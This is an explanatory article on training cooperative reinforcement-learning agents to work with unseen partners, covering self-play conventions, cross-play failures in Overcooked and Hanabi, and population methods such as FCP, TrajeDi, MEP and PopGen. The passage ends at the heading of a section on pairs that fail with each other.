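# Training Cooperative Agents for Unseen Partners: Evolved Incompatible Teammates and the Distribution Shift of Self-Play

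## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with new partners?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action until the task ends. The usual way to train a team is to have the agents practise with one another, or with copies of themselves, until they score well. Such teams can become very good and still do badly when an unfamiliar agent replaces one member, even if that agent was trained by the same program with a different random seed. Most remedies change the partners an agent trains with. Some train it with a varied population of partners, and others evolve partners that it cannot yet work with. A few vary the task instead, or let the agent adjust during play.

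The tasks use a shared reward. All agents receive the same number after every step, so none can gain at another's expense. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from each state of the environment to a probability for every available action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. J(π₁, π₂) is the expected return of two policies acting together, and the best response to π₂ is the π₁ that makes J largest.

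Self-play (SP) adjusts both policies at once to maximise J. If training converges, each policy is a best response to the other. But a task may have many such pairs, and nothing in the training favours the pair that another training run will find. Cross-play (XP) measures the resulting loss in performance by pairing policies from separate training runs. The ego agent is the agent that must later work with unseen partners, which are agents or people it meets only after training. Its teammates are the policies it meets during training.

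Self-play partners come to share a convention, an arbitrary but consistent way of doing the task that works only if both partners follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, where a driver who knows the rule can avoid oncoming cars without knowing where any of them is going. The paper treats a convention as a set of policies that earn a high return with each other. These sets may overlap because a policy can master several conventions, just as a person can speak both English and French.

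### Two names for working with strangers

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practicing together first. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) frame this as a problem for designers, such as firms building self-driving cars that will meet in traffic. The firms can agree on a learning method, but they cannot compare the strategies it produces, and each car's policy is fixed by the time the cars meet.

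Ad hoc teamwork is the older field. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The usual assumptions, listed in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), are that the agent has no plan agreed beforehand and no control over its teammates, and that the teammates behave collaboratively. The standard example is a robot that joins an existing football team. It may spend part of the match working out what the others can do, and it cannot expect them to have prepared for a newcomer, whereas the partner in Hu and colleagues' setting has.

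Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Du and colleagues use "ad hoc teamwork" as another name for the whole problem of novel partners, while Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, reserve "zero-shot coordination" for partners that arise from the same training process. A good score under either term therefore means little unless the reader knows which partners the agent was tested with.

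### Three test games

In Overcooked, two cooks in a small grid kitchen put onions in a pot, plate the finished soup and deliver it for a common reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted this environment from a video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Its kitchens are so narrow or awkwardly divided that the cooks have to work out who fetches what and who gives way.

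In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid to collect scattered food. Each agent and each piece of food has a numerical level. Agents standing next to a piece of food can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the food's level, so they often have to agree on which piece to go for first.

Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Together they must play the cards of each of five colours in ascending order, for at most 25 points. Players learn about their own cards from a limited supply of hints and by inference from their partners' actions, so partners can develop many private codes.

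### The lever game

Hu and colleagues isolate the problem in a much smaller game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they earn its reward; otherwise they earn nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Self-play controls both players during training, so it soon settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 over the lever worth 0.9, and earns 1 every time. Which of the nine it settles on depends on chance. If each run is equally likely to end on any of them, two agents from separate runs match with probability 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, and their expected return is about 0.11. If both had pulled the 0.9 lever, they would have earned 0.9, roughly eight times as much.

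The odd lever is worth choosing because it is the only one that two strangers can both identify. The others have no labels, and a partner may see them in a different order, so "the third from the left" may refer to a different lever for each player. Over 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1 when paired with themselves but failed when paired with agents from other runs. Agents trained by Other-Play, which randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game during self-play, settled on the odd lever, which pays 0.9, and still earned 0.9 when paired across runs.

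The 0.9 lever is safe only when both agents look for a choice a stranger could identify. An agent that chooses it with an ordinary self-play partner gets no reward, because self-play never settles on that lever.

Larger games show the same pattern. Kang and colleagues had four agents start from the centre of a five-by-five grid and walk to four different goals. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the goals, and each training run settles on one. Self-play agents scored 990.0 with their own copies and 77.4 with agents from other runs. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used a strong self-play method to train twelve agents, three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one of the pairs they inspected, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took the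 hint to mean it should play the second.

Cross-play scores between agents trained by the same method can also overstate how well an agent plays with new partners. A different self-play Hanabi agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. It averaged 9.15 with twenty members of a board game club, who each played one game with it.

### What shifts when the partner changes

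A trajectory is the record of an episode, with its states and actions in order. For two policies its probability is a product:

P(τ | π₁, π₂) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π₁(a¹ₜ | sₜ) · π₂(a²ₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ)

Here p gives the probability of each starting state, T represents the rules of the game, and the two factors between them are the players' choices at step t. (If a player sees only part of the state, its choice depends on what it has observed so far.) Self-play raises the average return over trajectories drawn from this distribution. Replacing π₂ with an unseen partner π̂₂ changes one factor at every step. The rules and π₁ stay the same, but the trajectories change, and training never optimised π₁ for the new ones. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) traces coordination failures to this mismatch. The distribution shift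 is the difference between the partners and situations an agent meets in training and those it meets when paired with an unseen partner. As *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song et al., 2021) observes, the partner is part of the environment from the ego agent's perspective, so a new partner amounts to a new environment.

The distribution shift happens all at once, when a new partner replaces the one from training. Designers usually freeze an agent's policy once training ends, and the new partner's policy may be fixed too. A partner that changes its policy during play is a separate problem. This problem also arises during training, where, as Du and colleagues explain, each agent's environment changes as the others improve. It arises again after training when the partners are people, because people learn as they play.

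The shift can hurt in two ways, which two toy games help separate. In the Button Game from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb, and Bob must guess the animal. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can guess correctly without any prior agreement with her. Agents from different self-play pairs still fail together, because each Alice favours a few buttons and her Bob lacks experience of the states in which other bulbs light up, so he never learns what those bulbs mean. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

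Ni and colleagues describe a game in which wider experience of that kind would not help. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters; Bob earns 1 for guessing the number and loses 1 for a wrong guess. One pair may learn to send 1, 2, 3 and 4 as A, B, C and D, and another pair as A, C, B and D. If Bob comes from one pair and Alice from the other, he reads 1 and 4 correctly and swaps 2 and 3, so on average they earn nothing. Bob has seen every letter thousands of times and each is as common as before. Only the link between letter and number has changed. That is a change in the distribution of trajectories as well, though no single observation would look odd to him. (The game reveals the number after each round, so a Bob able to learn during play could recover.)

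Unfamiliar states are the more dangerous of the two in long tasks, because the chance of meeting at least one grows with every step. Suppose, for illustration, that each step with a new partner has an independent 2% chance of taking the agent outside the situations it knows. The agent would then have only about a 0.03% chance (0.98⁴⁰⁰) of completing 400 steps without leaving them, and about half of all episodes would have left them by step 35. Leaving once doesn't always ruin an episode, since the agent may return by chance. But self-play gave it no practice in returning, and a poor action in one unfamiliar state can easily lead to an even less familiar one.

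### The Overcooked experiment of 2019

By 2019, programs trained by self-play had beaten experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, and they had not trained against people either. Carroll and colleagues argued that the shift to human opponents did them little harm because the games were competitive. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for the worst case can only benefit from an opponent's mistake. In their small worked example, such an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative version, the agent has no such guarantee. It expects its partner to play well, so it aims for an outcome worth 8 points and gets 1 when the human turns the wrong way.

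The Overcooked environment was built to test whether agents trained with copies of themselves fail with new partners. Two cooks work together to make and deliver soups. Each soup takes three onions and 20 steps of cooking, and each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. An episode lasts 400 steps. In one of the five kitchens, Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone.

They recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, and split the recordings in half. They then trained a model on each half to imitate human play. The first model served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a human at test time. The main comparison covered four kinds of agent, none of which had trained with the second model: self-play agents, agents from a population of three that trained together, the first imitation model itself, and an agent that had learned to respond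 to the first model. To estimate an upper limit on performance, they also trained an agent directly with the second model.

The self-play agents earned excellent returns with their own copies but far less with the stand-in human, where they struggled to match even the plain imitation model. The ceiling agent did much better with the same stand-in, so clumsy play by the stand-in does not explain the drop. The small population did no better than self-play, and the agent trained with the imitation model came closest to the ceiling.

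The effect was weaker with real people. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained on the human model did best in three kitchens and was about level with the best rival in the other two, and its overall advantage over self-play was significant (p = .01). That result excludes 41 episodes that Carroll and colleagues dropped, chiefly because the participants seemed more interested in provoking the agent than in cooking. With those episodes restored, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). They suspect that people closed part of the gap by adapting to the agent. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent kept trying to carry its soup right and then down, even when somebody was standing in the way, and participants learned to keep clear.

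Other failures were easy to see during play. In the kitchen with two useful pots, self-play agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent kept waiting for soup from the top one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on everyone walking in the same direction during a given part of the job, and they kept colliding with people who didn't.

### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions?

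Carroll and colleagues raised an objection to their own interpretation. The imitation model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it might help merely because the agent visits more states, with the model's resemblance to people hardly mattering. They thought this unlikely, partly because of their results with a planner. It recomputes the best joint plan after every step from the current state, so unfamiliar states are not a problem for it. The planner still did much worse with the stand-in human than with itself, apparently because its plans were based on a partner moving at optimal speed. They could run it in only two of the kitchens.

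Six years later, Gessler and colleagues tested the objection directly. For each kitchen, they trained ten ordinary self-play agents and ten more whose training episodes started from saved states. To collect these states, they periodically had the agents in the second group play each other and saved every tenth state. Each agent still trained only with itself. The averages were as follows.

| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, added states | Cross-play, added states |
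|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the five kitchens, even ordinary self-play agents do about as well with each other as they do in self-play. In the other three, results for pairs of ordinary agents vary widely around the cross-play average. Some pairs in Counter Circuit did as well as in self-play, while others failed completely. Adding states to training nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the trouble in Overcooked. The results in Forced Coordination support this, but those in Coordination Ring support it less well, because the gap there only fell from 118 to 71. The added states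 also came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so the test is weaker evidence about partners from outside that group.

Their new version of the game hides the recipe from one of the cooks, and adding states helps much less there. In the simplest kitchen of this kind, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with each other. With added states, the averages were 156 and −17. In the episodes, self-play agents passed on the recipe through private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Starting from a state that strangers produced does not teach an agent how strangers signal, because its partner for the rest of the episode is still its own copy.

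## How does training with a varied population reduce the shift?

Population methods widen the training distribution before an unseen partner arrives. The ego agent meets K teammates instead of its own copy and learns to maximise its average return with them:

(1/K) × Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

Each teammate leads the game into different situations, so the ego agent practises in states it would never reach in self-play. Conflicting conventions are harder to cover. If one teammate always pulls the first lever and another always pulls the fifth, no single choice suits both. The ego agent then needs a response that works with several conventions, or it must infer the partner's convention from its behaviour. In both cases, training helps only with partners that resemble a teammate in the population, so the methods differ mostly in how they build the population.

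Training several agents together is a poor way to produce a varied population. Carroll and colleagues had tried it with three agents and found no gain over self-play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that this is probably because agents that share a reward and practise with one another gradually come to play the same way.

### Fictitious Co-Play

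Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) separately trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed. It saves each agent three times: before any learning, when the agent first reaches half of its final reward, and at the end of training. The ego agent then trains with all 96 saved policies. Agents with different seeds can settle on different conventions, and the earlier checkpoints serve as less skilled partners without extra training. Since the saved policies no longer learn, the ego agent has to do all the adapting.

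The checkpoints mattered more than anything else Strouse and colleagues varied. With an imitation model standing in for a person, the FCP agent averaged 10.6 soup deliveries per episode across five Overcooked kitchens, against 4.7 for a version trained only with the finished agents. The figures were 11.2 and 6.9 with new self-play agents, and 8.6 and 1.0 with untrained partners that acted at random. Giving the teammates different network designs recovered part of the loss when the checkpoints were missing and added nothing when they were present. Half-trained agents wander about and stand in the way, so the benefit of the checkpoints fits the view that much of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states.

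In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method, in random order. After every second game, they stated which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the FCP agent delivered the most soups on average (p < .001 against each other agent), and participants preferred it to every other agent. One of the other agents had trained with a model that imitated human play, as the best agent of 2019 had. But that model learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so the comparison was a weak test of training with human data.

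The recordings of these games show a smaller shift in two ways. People stood still much of the time, which a fully trained self-play partner rarely does but an untrained checkpoint often does. In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used both almost equally, as the participants did, while all the other agents strongly favoured one.

Strouse and colleagues chose the population size of 32 by hand and warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. More seeds also would not help with every kind of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that accepts both onion and tomato soup, but tomatoes take many extra steps, so every well-trained self-play agent cooks onions. No agent in the population therefore behaves like a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes, and the FCP agent spoils that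 person's soups.

### Rewarding trajectories that differ

FCP leaves variety to chance. TrajeDi, short for Trajectory Diversity, makes it part of the training objective. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train n teammates and a common best response, BR, at the same time, so as to maximise

Σᵢ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + J(BR, BR) + α × JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

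The return terms reward every teammate for playing well with its own copy and with the best response. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far each policy's distribution over trajectories is, on average, from that of the whole population. It is zero when all members behave identically.

Comparing whole trajectories is crude, because two policies can count as different when they differ in only one action of a long episode. TrajeDi therefore has a discount γ that ranges from 0, where it compares the policies one action at a time, to 1, where it compares whole trajectories.

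Lupu and colleagues illustrate the method with a one-step game in which one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Ten combinations score 1. Eight lie on a diagonal, so each of those rows needs its own column. The other two combine the first column with either of the first two rows. Two strangers who both aim for that column succeed even if they disagree about the row. TrajeDi finds this solution because its two teammates must differ from each other and still work well with a common partner, and only the shared column allows both. In all 50 populations they trained, the best responses scored perfectly with each other. Without the divergence term, best responses did hardly better than chance in cross-play, and no better than agents trained alone.

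The gain was smaller in Hanabi, a large game. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) started from agents trained with Other-Play, which already averaged 23.65 of 25 points in cross-play. A best response to a pool of such agents scored 23.66, and adding TrajeDi raised this to 24.09. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) still uses the method, training several TrajeDi populations under different auxiliary rewards and letting their best responses vote on each action.

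### What maximum entropy training measures

Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) also builds variety into the objective, but at the level of single actions. Zhao and colleagues object that TrajeDi estimates gradients by reweighting entire trajectories, which can give the estimates unbounded variance. They start instead from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which gives an agent a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably.

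The entropy of a policy π in a given state is

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and it reaches the logarithm of the number of actions if all are equally likely. Zhao and colleagues add to it a measure of how much the members of a population disagree. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(πᵢ ‖ πⱼ) = Σₐ πᵢ(a) log[πᵢ(a)/πⱼ(a)], which is large when one policy often takes actions that the other almost rules out. Population diversity is the average entropy of the members plus the average divergence over all ordered pairs:

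PD = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(πᵢ ‖ πⱼ)

Population diversity is awkward to use as a reward because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population and the divergence has no upper limit. For example, two policies over two actions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), have a population diversity of 1.204. If the probabilities sharpen to 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to 2.308, and at 0.999 and 0.001 it reaches 3.454, though the two agents behave almost exactly as before. An agent could therefore keep gaining reward by making its probabilities more extreme.

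MEP replaces population diversity with population entropy, the entropy of the average policy:

PE = H(π̄), where π̄(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a)

Computing it takes one pass over the population, and it can never exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that it never exceeds population diversity either, so pushing it up also pushes up a floor under the original measure. The proof begins by adding the two terms of population diversity. The individual entropies cancel, leaving

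PD = −Σₐ π̄(a) × (1/n) Σⱼ log πⱼ(a)

The logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Replacing the average of logarithms with log π̄(a) therefore cannot raise the value of the whole expression, which becomes H(π̄).

### Noise or distinct strategies?

The replacement loses something, as a second population shows. Let both of its members choose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin.

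| | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the members | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Average divergence over pairs | 0.879 | 0 |
| Population diversity | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| Population entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The members of one population have nearly opposite policies, while every member of the other chooses each of the two actions with probability 0.5. Population diversity differs between the two populations, but population entropy is the same because both have an average policy of (0.5, 0.5).

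An identity explains why, and Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, include it in their description of MEP. Its derivation is short. Writing out the average policy in front of the logarithm gives

H(π̄) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a) log π̄(a)

Now replace log π̄(a) with log πᵢ(a) − log[πᵢ(a)/π̄(a)] and collect the terms:

H(π̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄)

The last term is the average divergence of the members from their average policy, which is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence, now over actions. Population entropy is the randomness within the members plus the disagreement between them. The opposed pair and the coin-tossing pair both have a population entropy of 0.693. In the opposed pair, 0.325 of this comes from randomness and 0.368 from disagreement, while in the coin-tossing pair all of it comes from randomness.

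The bonus rewards random actions as much as disagreement between agents, so only the task reward can favor distinct strategies over noise. A cook who acts at random delivers few soups, whereas two cooks with fixed but different routines can both deliver many. In states where a wasted step loses little reward, this preference is weak, and random movement is the easiest way to earn the bonus. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) avoids this problem by rewarding only the Jensen-Shannon term, which is zero for two agents that choose actions at random with the same probabilities.

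Some noise is useful, though, because a teammate who drops an onion in an odd place puts the ego agent in a state it would not otherwise see. But noise cannot provide practice with a teammate who consistently follows another convention. Disagreement between teammates' actions does not guarantee that practice either, since two cooks may act differently in a given state and still divide the work in the same way. This is one reason other researchers measure variety by how badly teammates work together.

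### Training the population

To build the population, MEP repeatedly picks one member at random, lets it play an episode with its own copy and updates it. After every step, the member's reward is

R − α log π̄(a)

where R is the game's reward, a is the action it took and α sets the weight of the bonus. Averaged over the population's choices, −log π̄(a) is exactly the population entropy. The rule pays for actions that are rare in the population as a whole. Suppose that in some state four of five agents always turn left and the fifth always turns right. Turning right then earns 1.609α (−log 0.2) and turning left only 0.223α. The others' habits make the fifth agent's choice valuable, and if they all switched to the right the premium would move to the left.

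Zhao and colleagues used five agents and, in most kitchens, α = 0.01. That is a gentle push. Overcooked has six actions, so population entropy cannot exceed log 6, or 1.792, and over 400 steps the bonus can average at most about 7 points, against 20 for one soup. The population entropies they measured show how little the push achieved at that weight:

| Weight α | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
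|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.971 | 1.120 | 0.878 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 1.057 | 1.139 | 0.840 | 1.079 | 1.151 |
| 0.04 | 1.194 | 1.353 | 1.122 | 1.460 | 1.791 |
| 0.05 | 1.127 | 1.364 | 0.996 | 1.703 | 1.791 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bonus raises entropy, and their results at the larger weights support this. At a weight of α = 0.01, entropy rose only slightly in most kitchens and fell in Coordination Ring. They trained with α = 0.04, where the effect is clear, only in Forced Coordination.

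With a large weight, the average policy on Counter Circuit reached an entropy of 1.791, which is almost the maximum, so it was close to uniform over all six actions. Five agents that never acted at random could reach at most log 5, or 1.609. By the identity, at least the remaining 0.182 comes from randomness within the agents' own policies, and the real amount may be much larger.

A video that Zhao and colleagues published with the paper gives the same impression. Without the bonus, the five pairs follow similar, synchronised routines in which one cook passes three onions and then a plate, and the other delivers the soup. With the bonus, a cook in one pair throws an onion to a random spot or passes two plates in a row, and a cook in another pair is hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as more diverse and more random.

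### Practising with the hardest teammates

Once the population is ready, MEP trains the ego agent with the beginner, middle and best versions of all five agents, saved much as in FCP. If the ego agent met these teammates equally often, it could raise its average score by improving further with the easy ones while neglecting the difficult ones. MEP therefore picks difficult teammates more often.

The simplest rule would make the probability of meeting a teammate proportional to 1/J, the inverse of the return the ego agent currently earns with it. For stability, Zhao and colleagues use ranks. The teammate with the highest return gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on up to n, and the probability is

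p(i) = rank(i)^β / Σⱼ rank(j)^β

Suppose the ego agent gets returns of 200, 100 and 50 with three teammates, which are ranked 1, 2 and 3. At β = 0, it is equally likely to play with each of them. At β = 1, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and at β = 3, the value used in the Overcooked experiments, they are about 0.03, 0.22 and 0.75. Using ranks prevents one very low return from dominating the sampling. If the return with the hardest teammate dropped from 50 to 1, sampling in inverse proportion to return would assign that teammate more than 98% of games, while its probability under the rank rule would stay the same.

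As β grows, the training objective approaches maximising the ego agent's worst return over the population. Zhao and colleagues show that if returns are smooth and learning steps are small enough, always choosing the hardest teammate leads to a local maximum of that worst return. Averaging over teammates does not guarantee this.

In a cooperative game, however, a low return may mean either that the ego agent is handling a good partner badly or that the partner is incompetent. The beginner versions in the MEP population know almost nothing about the task, so they are likely to stay at the top of the ranking however well the ego agent plays. If the five beginners hold the top five ranks out of fifteen, the rule at β = 3 assigns them 79% of all games. The ego agent then gets a lot of practice working around a helpless partner but rather little coordinating with a capable one.

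### A guarantee for partners close to the population

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound for a partner outside the population. They call two policies ε-close if, in every state and for every action, their probabilities differ by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Each step can then change the probability of a trajectory by at most that factor, and an episode has T steps. If the ego agent earns at least C with every teammate, and a human player is ε-close to one of them, then

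J(ego, human) > C × (1 − ε)ᵀ

(The argument needs rewards that are never negative, which holds in Overcooked.)

Over 400 steps, the guarantee shrinks quickly as ε grows. If C is 100 points, the bound is 67 points with ε = 0.001 and 1.8 points with ε = 0.01. Even the looser condition, ε = 0.01, requires a person to act almost exactly like a teammate from the population. If the teammate moves left with probability 0.50 in some state, the person must do so with a probability between 0.495 and 0.505, and must match the teammate as closely in every other state. No experiment measured how closely people match any member of the population. The proof also assumes that the person follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, whereas people remember what their partner did and change their play within a game.

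The bound describes the worst case, and an agent may do far better than that with a person who is not ε-close to any teammate it trained with. The bound is mainly useful for spelling out the reasoning behind population training, which is that good performance with a teammate carries over to similar partners, and a more varied population is more likely to include a teammate similar to a new partner. Experiments are needed to show how likely this is for real people.

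### MEP's own experiments

Zhao and colleagues compared MEP with TrajeDi in the row-and-column game from the TrajeDi paper. Best responses to MEP populations reached the shared column sooner than best responses to TrajeDi populations, for every TrajeDi setting they tried. The results date from 2021 and appeared at a conference in 2023.

The Overcooked experiments with MEP followed the 2019 protocol, using the same five kitchens and an imitation model in place of a person. Scores were the reward per 400-step episode, averaged over five random seeds. In all five kitchens, MEP scored higher than self-play, agents trained together in a population, TrajeDi, FCP and a variant of MEP that used population diversity itself as the bonus. The variant's lower scores are consistent with the concern about an unbounded reward.

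Leaving out either the entropy bonus or the prioritised sampling lowered the score. The bonus's effect is somewhat puzzling because entropy rose so little in most kitchens at the weight used. Perhaps a small change in the right states is enough to raise the score, or population entropy may be a poor summary of what the bonus changed.

Zhao and colleagues stress that MEP outperformed FCP with five agents to FCP's ten, both with saved checkpoints. However, they tested FCP only with five and ten agents, and it did better with ten. Strouse and colleagues had originally used 32. The experiment therefore shows that MEP gets more out of a small population, but not how it compares with FCP at its original size.

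To test the agents with people, Zhao and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each person play with only one kind of agent. Averaged over the kitchens, MEP agents scored higher with people than TrajeDi and FCP agents did, and about as high as pairs of people. Zhao and colleagues took the scores for self-play and for agents trained together from the 2019 study. They considered this fair because the procedure was the same, but the studies had different participants, which could account for part of MEP's advantage over self-play. The comparisons with TrajeDi and FCP do not have this problem. The paper reports neither the number of new participants nor a significance test.

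The recorded games show the flexibility the method is meant to produce. In Coordination Ring, the MEP agent carried soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person stood, while the self-play agents carried it in only one direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, the MEP agent usually filled the pot, as the self-play agents did, but also delivered the soup when its partner was busy. The method's designers selected these games, and other groups have since re-run both MEP and FCP.

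### Teammates written as programs

In October 2026, Teiletche and colleagues published PopGen, which drops the entropy bonus but keeps MEP's sampling rule. They argue that teammates may differ in their trajectories or actions yet follow the same strategy. For example, two cooks can take different paths through a kitchen while both only carry onions. PopGen instead has a language model name the strategies in words and then write each teammate as a program.

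The language model first receives a description of the game. It then proposes more behaviours than needed, such as a cook who specialises in filling the pot, and estimates how probable each one is. A further call merges these candidates and keeps the best. To measure variety, Teiletche and colleagues convert each behaviour's description into a vector and average the distances between all pairs.

The model then writes a Python function for each description, which chooses an action at every step. A second model checks whether the teammate behaves as described in the resulting games. If it doesn't do so often enough, an adviser model explains what went wrong and the first model tries again, up to five times. This raised the share of games that matched the description from 56.7% to 66.3% in starting positions that the loop had not used.

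The ego agent trains with four such programs, and the rank rule at β = 1 makes it meet the difficult ones more often. For comparison, Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with populations from self-play, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, a method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) that adds teammates who do badly with the existing ones. The unseen partners were four simple hand-written scripts for each game, which the language model never saw. In Overcooked, two only supply onions or start the pot, and two only plate and serve. The kitchen was a large open room, and the agents also earned rewards for intermediate steps. The average team rewards over five runs were as follows.

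| Ego agent trained with | With its training teammates | With the four unseen partners | With the worst unseen partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen programs | 211.7 | 120.9 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 313.0 | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| Self-play agents | 133.8 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| FCP | 157.3 | 40.5 | 0.0 |
| MEP | 126.1 | 33.8 | 2.3 |

The drop from the first column to the second gives a rough measure of the distribution shift, though some of the drop may come from partners that are harder to work with. PopGen agents lost 43% of their reward, while agents trained with MEP, FCP or CoMeDi lost more than 70%. PopGen's average varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 59, so its lead over CoMeDi here is uncertain.

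PopGen also had the highest average in the other three games. Its lead was clear in Level-Based Foraging (0.87 against 0.81 for self-play) and in a hunting game where two predators can catch small prey alone or large prey together (1.59 against 1.30 for MEP). The lead was again within the variation between runs in a game where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks (1.70 against 1.56 for CoMeDi). Fourteen of the sixteen scripted partners scored highest with the PopGen agent. The other two, the plate-and-serve scripts in Overcooked, did much better with CoMeDi.

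The zeros arose because most self-play pairs in this kitchen spent their time fetching onions and filling the pot. An ego agent trained with such teammates never needs to fetch an onion, so it is useless to a partner who only serves. The PopGen agent did whichever job its partner didn't, filling the pot or serving. But serving also rounded to 0% of task steps for all twenty self-play agents that Teiletche and colleagues examined. The supposedly expert members of the FCP population had not learned to complete the task, which may explain its poor result as much as any lack of variety. The FCP population also came from four seeds instead of 32, and the MEP population had four members and no saved beginners.

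A further experiment isolates the effect of variety better because it uses only PopGen populations. Teiletche and colleagues always trained the ego agent with eight teammates in Overcooked but changed how many of the eight were distinct programs. With one or two distinct programs, every agent failed completely with at least one unseen partner. With three or more, the return with the worst partner rose, averaging up to 39. Adding a fourth program raised the average return by 34%, and adding more made little difference.

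They also tested whether the gain depends on writing the teammates as code. They had a language model write a reward function for each behaviour from the same descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to train a teammate on each function. These teammates matched their descriptions in 43% of games, compared with 66% for the coded teammates, and ego agents trained with them scored lower in all four games than those trained with coded teammates. Each took about 48 minutes to produce, compared with eight seconds for a coded teammate.

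PopGen has not yet been tested with people. Its scripted test partners each have one narrow job. They are more like PopGen's population, which is made of programs built around named roles, than like the neural networks in the other populations, so the test probably favours PopGen.

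## Why measure the difference between teammates by how badly they fit together?

Two teammates can move through a game in very different ways and still need the same behavior from their partner. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* with two landmarks, A and B. The ego agent and its teammate earn a reward only if they go to the same landmark. Suppose every teammate in the population walks to A, each by a different winding route. TrajeDi compares trajectories and MEP compares actions, so this population would count as varied under both. But an ego agent trained with it learns to walk to A whatever its partner does, and fails with any partner that goes to B. If one teammate instead walks straight to A and another straight to B, their paths differ less, but the ego agent has to learn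 to follow its partner.

Rahman and colleagues call a difference between two teammates superficial if the same best response works with both. Teammates that differ only superficially waste places in the population, which usually has room for only a few. Returns can help detect them, because if two teammates need different responses, a partner that suits one should do badly with the other. Cross-play then becomes part of the training objective as well as a test of finished agents.

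### Training pairs that fail with each other

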